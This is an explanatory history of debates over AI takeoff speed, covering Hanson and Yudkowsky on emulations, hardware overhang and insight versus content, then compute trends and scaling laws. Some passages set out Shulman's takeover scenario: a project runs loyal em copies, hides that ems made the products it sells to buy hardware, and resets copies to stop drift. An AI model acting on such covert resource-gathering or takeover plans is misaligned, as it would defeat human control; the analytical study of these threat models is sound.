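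Ten years earlier, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson had described a model of the economy of such a world, in which machines can replace human workers as well as help them. Growth in the model could easily become ten times faster or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices do. A later version, *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), explains the mechanism. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs at which they are far better than people, and this raises human wages. As they get cheaper, they also take over jobs at which they are only slightly better, and a person can't charge more than a machine that does the same work. With Hanson's figures, growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing improves. The economy would double about every two years instead of every sixteen or seventeen.

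The model takes improvements in computing as given, so it does not depend on AI designing better chips, and Hanson considered the estimates conservative. Hardware prices mattered more in his economics than in Yudkowsky's argument. They determined how cheap machine workers would get and how fast the economy would grow, but they did not determine how anyone would make the machines intelligent.

### A workforce of copies

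Carl Shulman, another guest contributor, thought Hanson's scenario could easily end in a takeover. The leading project could scan a few skilled people who shared an ideology. It would then have millions of researchers with exactly the same aims, instead of the thousands of ordinary experts it previously had to hire. The copies could buy up much of the world's existing hardware, run on it at high speed and make themselves even cheaper to run. Shulman argued that copying would make it easy to build cartels of a size and cohesion that no group of humans had ever achieved.

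He expressed part of this as a model in a post of his own. Let $s$ be the research that has gone into ems so far, in researcher-years, $h$ the amount of hardware the project has, and $e$ the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The ems do the research, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s),$$

where $e$ rises with $s$ because research makes ems cheaper to run. Shulman treated $h$ as fixed in the short run. He argued that steady doubling would require $e$ to depend on $s$ in one very specific way, and that an explosion would follow immediately if the project then got ten times as much hardware.

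The equation supports a slightly weaker claim. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but the curve keeps its shape. If $e$ is proportional to $s$, research doubles at regular intervals whatever $h$ is, and ten times the hardware shortens a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. Whether growth slows down, stays steady or runs away depends on $e(s)$, which describes how quickly further savings get harder to find. Still, the distinction might not matter to a competitor who needs a year for each doubling. Later takeoff models used similar equations.

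Shulman thought a government would probably nationalize any such project and give it a large share of the country's server farms. If not, the project could pay for hardware by selling games, books and music online without revealing that ems had made them.

Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion" because, although cheap ems would make their owner rich, anyone else with wealth could invest in research too. Yudkowsky replied that whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of *opportunity cost*. A firm that uses an em for its own research gives up what someone else would have paid to rent it, so it gets no discount by being its own customer. Miller added that a competitor with good prospects could raise all the money it needed from investors. Shulman answered that the leader would do better to keep its ems to itself for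 a while, because selling them would give away the design and with it the monopoly. Opportunity cost is standard economics, but Hanson's argument depends on a market for ems, and Shulman was worried about what a project might do before it opened one.

Hanson also doubted that copies would stay united. He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Profit-seeking projects would mostly scan people who were sane and could earn a lot, and such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. Shulman replied that a project could prevent drift by regularly resetting its ems to saved copies.

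The next day, he posed a dilemma about Hanson's competitive economy. Most ems would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, and whole groups of copies would lose it and die whenever a more productive em came along. He argued that an owner could also use ems who accepted this quietly to take over the world, and that ems who didn't accept it would probably seize the owners' capital. This is a little too simple, because an em could obey the law on debts without obeying one employer in everything. But it does show that Hanson's peaceful outcome depends on ems being rather docile.

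In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, where Hanson described a case that "fits much more of [Yudkowsky's] concerns". In this case, an emulation that is almost right doesn't work, but one that is right works as well as a person. What happens then depends on which technology is ready last. If computers are last, the first ems are expensive and nobody can make many of them. If the models of how brain cells behave are last, computing may already be very cheap, and the first team to succeed can make a great many ems at once. Hanson called this a "computing cost overhang", or hardware overhang. Scanners worried him less, because he expected a big consortium to form and pay for the last scan. He thought it relatively unlikely that computing would be cheap by the time the cell models were ready. Even so, in his argument the price of hardware now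 affected who would end up in control as well as when ems would go on sale.

An audience member then asked whether a faster transition would be more likely to stay in one place. Hanson said it depended on how fast everything else was going, since a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. By the same standard, the one-year lead he had allowed the first em project in 2008 could be large if growth took off before competitors caught up.

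### Architecture against content

Most of the evening was about what makes a brain powerful. Hanson thought it was mainly content, meaning the many things a brain knows and the routines and strategies it has learned. He compared a mind to a city, as he had in a February 2010 post. The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and he attributed most of that value to how the people there are organized. Someone who discovered a deep theory of cities could build a better New York on cheap land elsewhere and make trillions. Hanson argued that nobody worries about this because cities work mostly through many details that people have got right over time. At Jane Street, he predicted that a beautifully planned city in the desert would attract few residents.

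Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. He argued that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because the human genome has only about 30,000 genes and most of its 750 megabytes is probably junk. Judging from textbooks on cognitive science and probabilistic reasoning, he guessed that building a mind would take "about ten more insights" as big as the best ones people already had. He was sure the number wasn't one or a thousand, and doubted it was a hundred. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments.

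The number of insights needed to build a mind affects how far ahead one team can get. Suppose the insights are equally useful and each team has an even chance of having found each one. If ten are needed, a typical team has five, give or take 1.6, so a lucky team can easily have twice as many as an unlucky one. If 10,000 are needed, a typical team has 5,000, give or take 50, and the leader is only a percent or two ahead. Nobody did this calculation in 2011, and it leaves out insights that make others easier to find, which were the kind Yudkowsky cared about most. But Hanson made the same point in words, arguing that if one team has thirty insights that others lack, the others probably have thirty that it lacks, and that both sets leak to other teams.

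Yudkowsky replied that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and used little of what other projects' systems had learned, much as species don't exchange genes. Hanson thought this was typical of researchers making demonstrations and would change once there was an industry. The inventor of a new car can ignore filling stations, but a car industry has suppliers, repair shops and shared standards. Firms that move to Silicon Valley also accept that some of their secrets will leak, because they learn their neighbours' secrets in return.

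The chimpanzee was Yudkowsky's strongest example. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans and have almost exactly the same brain areas. The two lines separated only about five million years ago, too recently for much complex new machinery to evolve. Yet chimpanzees play no real part in the economy, and there is no branch of science in which more relevant experience lets them outperform humans. A modest change in brain architecture seems to have outweighed everything that other animals had accumulated over many millions of years.

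Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Early humans had language, free hands and wider ranges, so they could pass on what they learned and had more use for it. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones after that. Two species could therefore differ greatly in what they achieve without a big difference in how well their brains work. He thought chimpanzees were clever enough for many simple jobs but didn't hold them because, like most animals, they won't take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson replied that plenty of laboratory roles don't require much intelligence.

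This reply still leaves a role for architecture, since something had to make human language possible, and Hanson granted that something had changed. He wanted to know how many more such changes were left to find, and a single example can't settle that. The example also doesn't show that an AI would leave other AIs behind. In 2008 Hanson had pointed out that humans couldn't pass their new abilities to chimpanzees because species boundaries blocked the transfer of genes, whereas people routinely copy each other's inventions. Yudkowsky had answered that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, humans couldn't install a better algorithm in their own cortex.

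Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to learn from Lenat, whose program Eurisko had improved itself for a while and then stopped. Lenat concluded that it had stopped because it had too little knowledge. He started Cyc so that people could enter knowledge by hand until a machine had enough to read and learn for itself. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that researchers could get only so far by adjusting a system's architecture before somebody had to "bite the Content bullet". Hanson defended this view in his post "I Heart Cyc". He argued that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, other serious AI projects should want to import what Cyc had collected.

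Yudkowsky didn't think Cyc had any knowledge worth importing. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc could do little except perhaps count and check simple logic. Hanson objected that this was a bad test of the knowledge people use in conversation, because anyone would fail it if every word they spoke or heard turned into a random symbol.

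By 2011 Cyc contained a great deal of knowledge but still didn't learn quickly. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Lenat's theory, while Hanson suggested that Cyc might need more content, or content of a different kind or format. Hanson may have been right, but nobody had said how much content would be enough, so it was hard to tell what result would have changed his mind.

### Old methods on cheaper hardware

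Before the debate at Jane Street, 45 audience members agreed with Yudkowsky that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did, and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, 32 agreed and 33 disagreed, and many more were undecided. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post of 3 July 2011, Hanson said that the result probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates, and restated his position.

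Hanson left out the advantages of silicon and an AI's ability to rewrite its own code, because every competing AI team would have them. He argued that a single team could get far ahead only by finding a powerful new insight into thinking in general. He then answered Yudkowsky's reasons for believing that such insights remained to be found. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, for example, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that intelligence is one thing. Hanson thought the correlation might arise because people who are clever in different ways have children together, or because of some general feature of brain chemistry. Yudkowsky also considered science a master trick that had worked in one field after another. Hanson replied that science needed enough people communicating with each other, not a change in the brain.

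Hanson also gave five reasons of his own for thinking that powerful insights into architecture are rare. Among them, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, as studies of innovation have found, and that the great changes in human history seem to have come from better ways of spreading innovations. He also cited older AI researchers, who say that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko.

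Hanson's fifth reason was that most successes in AI come when computing gets cheap enough for people to run old methods "more vigorously". He added that the biggest recent successes came from combining many small contributions and owed little to new architecture. He cited Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February. He also cited an essay by Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, on how large amounts of data had done better than elegant theories of language.

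If the fifth reason is right, it weakens Yudkowsky's case more than the other four do, because researchers can follow the falling price of computing power but may have to wait for somebody to have a missing insight. The fifth reason also fits poorly with Hanson's faith in Cyc. In Norvig's examples, the content came from masses of existing text, which computers had become cheap enough to process, rather than from facts that people had typed in.

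The post was also a change of emphasis for Hanson. In 1998 he had questioned Moravec's claim that progress in AI follows hardware. At Jane Street, four days before the post, he had said that computers hadn't greatly changed the economy's growth rate and that computation alone wasn't much of an advantage in innovation. The two positions are compatible, because AI can depend on cheap computing even if most of the economy doesn't, but Hanson didn't discuss how they fit together.

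The post ends by predicting that superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing resources, and only in small part to general improvements in architecture. This is the closest the debate came to the view that scaling later made common. Hanson used the prediction to argue that no single team would take over the world, and he didn't estimate how much an old method improves with ten times the computing power.

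## Weighing hardware against software, 2010 to 2014

In October 2010, nine months before Hanson credited cheap computing with most of AI's successes, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a conference in Munich. The paper began with a version of Moravec's forecast, in which software follows cheap hardware within two decades and human-level AI probably exists before 2060. Critics usually doubted that software would follow from cheap hardware, and Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right.

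The day after the talk, Sandberg (2010) summarized the evidence in *Why early singularities are softer*. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many areas the link between hardware and progress was weak, and better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare inventions that had to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

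The course of takeoff then depends on whether hardware or software is ready last. If hardware is last, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, and growth will depend on getting more chips. If software is last, hardware will have kept improving, leaving the kind of overhang that Yudkowsky had described in "Hard Takeoff". The AI's owners could immediately run many copies, run it faster, or make it bigger. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that starts at about the pace of Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one.

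An example with invented numbers shows how much the order matters. Suppose a project can afford the hardware for one AI in year $T_h$, the software is ready in year $T_s$, and the computing power that the project's budget buys doubles every $d$ years. When the software arrives, the project can run

$$C = 2^{(T_s - T_h)/d}$$

copies. At one doubling every two years, a wait of about 7 years gives 10 copies, and a wait of about 47 years gives 10 million. Suppose also that the world has 10,000 AI researchers and that each copy does the work of one of them. Ten copies add 0.1% to the workforce, and on the same budget it would take another twenty years before the copies equalled the humans in number. Ten million copies outnumber the humans a thousand to one on the first day.

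The contrast is less extreme if Sandberg was right about why software is slow. If 10,000 people can't do ten years' work in one year, then 10 million copies won't work a thousand times as fast as 10,000 people. If the software allows it, the project could instead run 10,000 copies at a thousand times human speed, and each would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. That would help with inventions that have to come in sequence, but much less with experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

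Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. But Hanson's picture of AI fits that description fairly well. If software improves in thousands of small steps, people will put new hardware to use as they go, and no large unused stock will have built up by the last step. Hardware might also stop getting cheaper. Sandberg's argument is strongest if one missing discovery keeps AI from working at all. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, repeated his argument and wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck.

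The argument also made faster chips look dangerous, since every year of Moore's law would add to the eventual jump. Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law but doubted anyone would want to. He preferred speeding up brain scanning, so that emulations might arrive while hardware was still scarce. He admitted that this could still lead to a jump if neuroscience turned out to be the last obstacle. Hanson also described that case at Jane Street the next summer.

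### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast his side of the 2008 debate as a problem about investment. A mind can use its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed, which yields more thinking to reinvest. He called this yield the *return on cognitive reinvestment* and again used the uranium pile's $k$ to classify the possible outcomes.

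If $k$ is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Suppose an AI that puts in $w$ units of work gets back only $\log_{10} w$, so that 1,000 units return 3. Reinvesting those 3 raises the return to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. If $k$ is slightly above 1, AI grows roughly as the world economy does, which is how Yudkowsky understood Hanson's position. If $k$ is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the result is an intelligence explosion.

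The speed of reinvestment matters as much as its size. The reaction in Fermi's pile took two minutes to double because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same $k$, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, building a chip factory would take far longer than rewriting code. Yudkowsky pointed out that an investment returning a hundredfold in a year is far worse than one returning 0.1% an hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expected an AI to improve its code and obtain existing computers long before it waited for better chips, and he no longer thought Moore's law would play much of a role.

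He also ranked the uses of a given amount of computing power, putting better-designed minds first, bigger or faster minds second, and more minds last. His clearest evidence came from chess. Deep Blue did 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second and was rated about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor doing 2.4 billion. In principle, a player with a 500-point advantage takes about 95% of the points. Ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable. But the operation counts leave out Deep Blue's special chess chips, so they probably understate the software's contribution.

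Yudkowsky's evidence from brains is harder to interpret. He argued that better algorithms must account for most of the difference between humans and australopithecines, because natural selection changes the size of an organ easily and would have produced humans much sooner if a brain four times the size were enough. But human ancestors' brains did grow, which suggests that better algorithms also made additional brain tissue more valuable. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 19% of its body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking were worth little, its descendants would evolve smaller brains and use the energy for something else. Human ancestors evolved larger ones, so the value of additional brain tissue must have risen. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

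Conversely, an improvement to an algorithm is worth more to someone with more hardware to run it on. Yudkowsky compared this to a million-dollar innovation that makes a company 1% more efficient, which is a terrible purchase for a ten-million-dollar company but a great one for a billion-dollar company. His ranking is therefore less secure than it looks, because if hardware and algorithms raise each other's value, the better investment depends on how much of each a project already has.

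The main lesson Yudkowsky drew from brains was that intelligence had improved without exponential increases in computing power. He also argued that AI has no fixed hardware threshold, because better algorithms keep changing how much a given machine can do, and he called attempts to predict AI's arrival by graphing Moore's law "entirely pointless". He expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", but he couldn't rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start. He listed three ways an intelligence explosion might begin, one of which was somebody with money putting an unprecedented amount of computing power into algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale". The companies that later scaled up deep learning came closer to these two hardware-heavy scenarios than to the one he expected.

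### A request for curves

Yudkowsky conceded that his 2008 model had made only "vague qualitative predictions". He now wanted people to write down each position in the debate as a set of growth curves that map investment to ability, and to state which curves history had already ruled out. The next step would be to put all the positions into a common format for comparison. Finally, somebody might build a single model with a probability attached to every curve. He expected even that model to give only a few rough yes-or-no answers, but he was fairly sure that it would answer yes to FOOM.

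Yudkowsky wanted to know, for example, how chess programs improve with computing power and with the hours people spend on the algorithms, which is close to the production function Hanson had asked Moravec for in 1998. This was a change from 2008, when Yudkowsky had told Hanson that it had never occurred to him that his view should yield numbers. He still distrusted simply extending trends, and gave an example from economics. Economists had measured a tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. He had raised the same problem in 2008 about extending Moore's law to a time when humans no longer design the chips.

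### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, provided an equation that covers hardware, algorithms and content alike:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

Here $I$ is a system's intelligence. *Optimization power*, $O$, is the quality-adjusted effort to improve the system, and *recalcitrance*, $R$, is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom said the expression would be "merely qualitative" until somebody specified how to measure its terms. He used it to ask whether a system that had just reached human level would be easy to improve further, and in what way.

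For hardware, he thought the answer was probably yes. Twice the money buys about twice the computers, so a project whose AI runs on one PC could give it thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. Custom chips might multiply that by another ten to a hundred. An AI that already needed a supercomputer would be much more expensive to scale, and if many people wanted to run digital minds, they would bid up the price of computing.

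Content might be even easier. Bostrom imagined an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington system that processed 500 million web pages. At first, its ignorance might offset its speed and leave it at roughly human level. Within weeks, it would have read the Library of Congress. He called such a stock of ready-made knowledge a *content overhang*, by analogy with hardware overhang. Hanson had used the importance of content to argue against a sudden local takeoff, but in this scenario content makes one more likely, because humanity has already done the slow work of accumulating it.

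Progress in algorithms was the hardest to judge. If one key insight was missing, finding it might take an AI from below human level to far above it in one step. Progress could also go unnoticed for a while. For example, a system might have both a set of specialized tricks and a general reasoner, and answer each question with whichever is better. While the reasoner is worse than the tricks, improving it doesn't change the system's answers. Once it overtakes them, the whole system improves as fast as the reasoner does.

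A reader of *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objected to both overhangs. The reader asked why an AI able to read at great speed would not already have read most of the Internet while learning to read, and why the project had bought so little hardware if it was cheap and useful. Another reader suggested that an AI might suddenly become able to use these resources, but conceded that this sudden change would need explaining. The objection proved right about content, since language models later learned to read by processing enormous amounts of text from the Internet.

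### The point of crossover

Bostrom also expected $O$ to rise. People would put more money and effort into a promising system, and eventually the system would reach the *crossover*, the point beyond which most of its improvement comes from its own work. The reading-group post used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If employees spend 0.5% of their work time on searches and Google makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. The post also compared government funding for renewable energy with measures of technical progress. Funding rose steeply around 1980, yet some of the progress curves were almost straight, so more effort doesn't always bring visibly faster improvement.

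To show what crossover could do, Bostrom supposed that outside effort stays constant at $c$ while a system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if the system gets easier to improve as it gets better, with $R = 1/I$. Once the AI adds its own effort, equal to $I$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I.$$

At crossover $I = c$, so the effort has doubled. The next doubling of capacity takes 7.5 months, and capacity goes to infinity 18 months after crossover. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and expected physical limits to keep capacity finite.

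The example depends on effort having been constant. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the historical doublings of hardware took steadily increasing effort. Some algebra, which is neither Bostrom's nor Thorstad's, shows what is at stake. If effort grew as $I^a$ while capacity grew exponentially, then $R$ must be proportional to $I^{a-1}$. An AI that supplies all the effort itself, with $O = I$, will then improve at a rate proportional to

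$$I^{\,2-a}.$$

With $a = 0$ this gives Bostrom's explosion, and with $a = 1$ it gives ordinary exponential growth. For values of $a$ in between, growth still reaches infinity in a finite time, but later than with $a = 0$. Yudkowsky had observed that Intel's chips improved faster than its spending on them grew, which would put $a$ below 1. Thorstad's correction therefore weakens the example but doesn't necessarily remove the explosion.

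However, those figures are for chips, and $I$ is supposed to be intelligence. Thorstad also points out that AI systems have improved much more slowly than hardware. A commenter in the reading group asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as smart, or only smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Bostrom's equation gives different takeoffs depending on the answer. Sandberg had simply assumed that an AI's effective intelligence was proportional to its hardware.

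In chess, each doubling of computing power raised a program's rating by a roughly steady amount. Nobody had a comparable curve for general ability, and without one even close colleagues could disagree enormously. Yudkowsky reported that his median date for AI and Shulman's were forty-five years apart. He also wanted to know how much an AI project would gain from smarter researchers compared with a thousand times as much computing power, but he didn't expect strong data on the question. Researchers got a partial answer once they began plotting language models' errors against the compute used to train them.

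## How scaling made compute the measured driver, 2012 to 2022

Before anyone drew such curves for language models, the ImageNet image-recognition contest had changed many researchers' minds about hardware. Contestants' programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories, such as goldfish and container ships. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that became known as AlexNet. Its five best guesses didn't include the correct category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

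A *neural network* is made of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. Training changes the strength of each connection, called a *parameter*, to gradually reduce the network's errors. Most of AlexNet's design was old. Backpropagation, the procedure for finding which way to adjust each parameter, had become popular in 1986, and Yann LeCun had trained a similar kind of network to read handwritten digits in 1989. But AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky wrote code that split the network between two video-game graphics cards, which went through the images about 90 times in five or six days.

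The team also used some newer ideas. One was a simpler kind of unit, which learned six times faster than the usual kind in one test. Another was dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network can't just memorize its examples. The winning score came from averaging seven networks, and a single one got 18.2% wrong. Still, Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets to become available". AlexNet fits well with what Hanson had written a year earlier, that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods more vigorously.

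Yudkowsky remembered the history differently. In late 2021 he told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that big neural networks hadn't worked for a long time. Backpropagation carries corrections backwards through the layers, and each layer can shrink or enlarge them. If each layer halves a correction, less than half a percent is left after eight layers. Yudkowsky dated the revival to about 2006, when Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov found better starting values by training a network one layer at a time. Ngo doubted that the break was so clear, since neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly steadily for decades. AlexNet didn't need the 2006 method, but its simpler units also helped keep corrections from shrinking away. Faster chips alone would probably not have produced AlexNet in 1990, and its algorithms would have achieved much less on the chips available then.

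### Counting the operations

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, of the AI company OpenAI, measured how much hardware people were now using. For *AI and Compute*, they counted the arithmetic operations in the final training runs of well-known systems. A network's design is enough for an estimate. AlexNet does about 0.7 billion multiply-and-add steps to label one image, and each step is two operations. Training on an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as labelling it, because the computer also has to work out the corrections. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the total is

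$$1.2\times10^{6}\times 90\times 0.7\times10^{9}\times 2\times 3\approx 4.5\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

When a paper gave too little detail for this, Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the chips had run at about a third of their top speed, and multiplied that speed by the number of chips and the training time.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet had five years earlier. With a doubling every two years, the increase would have been about sevenfold. Most of the growth therefore came from people buying more chips and running them for longer. Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress before 1990 partly on shrinking budgets, but his forecasts assumed a fixed budget and falling prices, and left out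 the possibility that somebody would multiply the budget by thousands.

Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the analysis with 123 systems going back to the 1950s. They found slower growth than Amodei and Hernandez had. They treated the biggest company projects as a separate trend, which began in late 2015 with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems.

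| Systems | Doubling time | Growth if it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) | about 20 months | 64-fold |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) | about 6 months | about a millionfold |
| Largest company models, from late 2015 (Sevilla and colleagues) | about 10 months | about 4,000-fold |
| Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 (Amodei and Hernandez) | 3.4 months | about 40 billion-fold |

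The 3.4-month trend didn't last. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly 700,000 times as much as AlexNet. If the trend had continued, it would have taken more than 100 million times as much.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and reward, generalized the pattern in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, writing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thought researchers kept missing this because the available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so the natural way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a longer period, computing gets far cheaper, and the built-in knowledge makes the system harder to scale up. Deep search beat chess programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and statistical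 methods beat speech recognition programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton singled out search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computing power. Both are algorithms, so algorithms still mattered in his argument. He advised researchers to choose ones that can use whatever hardware becomes available, and to stop trying to write down the contents of minds. This advice counts against Cyc, the database of hand-typed common sense that Hanson admired. It is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view in 2008 that people would first have to understand how intelligence works.

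The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that human ingenuity had moved into work such as designing networks like AlexNet to recognize an object anywhere in an image. That is true, but people needed to have that idea only once, and faster chips have since made it more useful.

Sutton argued from examples, and the trend studies covered systems that people already considered important. A laboratory might spend more on whatever is already working. To find out what compute does by itself, researchers had to keep the method the same and vary the compute.

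### Curves for loss

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A *language model* predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its score on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its *loss* is the average of these scores. The score is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with about a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters. Most were *transformers*, a network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017, and some used an older design for comparison. The formulas below are for the transformers.

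The loss fell along a smooth curve. With compute $C$, divided as well as possible between a bigger model and longer training,

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_c \approx 3.1\times10^{8}\ \text{petaflop/s-days}.$$

A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the number of parameters $N$, when there is plenty of text, and for the number of training tokens $D$, when the model is big enough:

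$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}.$$

Formulas like these are called *scaling laws*. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference within a broad range. In 2013 Yudkowsky had asked for curves that map investment to ability, and scaling laws provided them, at least for the ability to predict text.

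GPT-3 was a test of whether the loss curve set by smaller models would hold at a larger scale. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and nearly the same design. Its loss came close to the curve. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he wasn't impressed by people who draw a smooth graph of the past unless somebody had used that graph at the time to predict the right capabilities. He did count GPT-3 as some evidence for Amodei's views, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But it didn't convince him that a much larger GPT would match a human.

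Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. By their fit, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times as big and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They had trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

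$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term is the loss that remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Since training takes about $6ND$ operations, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one of these added losses only by increasing the other. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute should be used to increase each by a factor of about 3.2. They suggested that Kaplan's team got a different answer partly because it hadn't adapted its training schedule to the length of each run.

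DeepMind's own model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was too big for the amount of text it had seen. The formula adds about 0.05 to its loss for limited size and 0.25 for limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. On a broad exam of school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%. This improvement in method came from studying compute and required no extra compute.

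The formula's constants are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they had reconstructed from the paper's charts. They got a floor of about 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. The new exponents are more consistent with the paper's own advice to scale model size and training data equally.

### Ten thousand times the compute

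In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky had guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI's optimization ten times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25. With the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan's curve, the same increase in compute divides the loss by

$$10{,}000^{0.05} = 10^{0.2} \approx 1.6.$$

Increasing compute from one petaflop/s-day to 10,000 lowers the loss from 2.66 to 1.68. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Loss and optimization speed are different quantities, so these returns are not directly comparable with Yudkowsky's guess, although they look much worse.

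Loss is a logarithm, so the size of an improvement depends on how one expresses it. When the loss falls from 2.66 to 1.68, the typical probability of the right token rises from 7% to 19%, which is nearly three times as high. The probability of a whole passage of 100 tokens rises by a factor of more than 10⁴². With Hoffmann's formula the answer changes again, because only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink. If a laboratory divides its compute well, that part falls about fourfold for 10,000 times the compute. A model with a loss of 2.70 would get to about 1.94, so the total would fall by a factor of only 1.4. (The two teams used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable.)

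Optimization speed, in Yudkowsky's sense, is how quickly a system finds improvements. Getting from loss to speed takes a second relation, which nobody had measured. Yudkowsky's guess and Kaplan's curve would both be right if speed $v$ rose as the fifth power of $1/L$:

$$v \propto L^{-5} \quad\text{and}\quad L \propto C^{-0.05} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \propto C^{0.25}.$$

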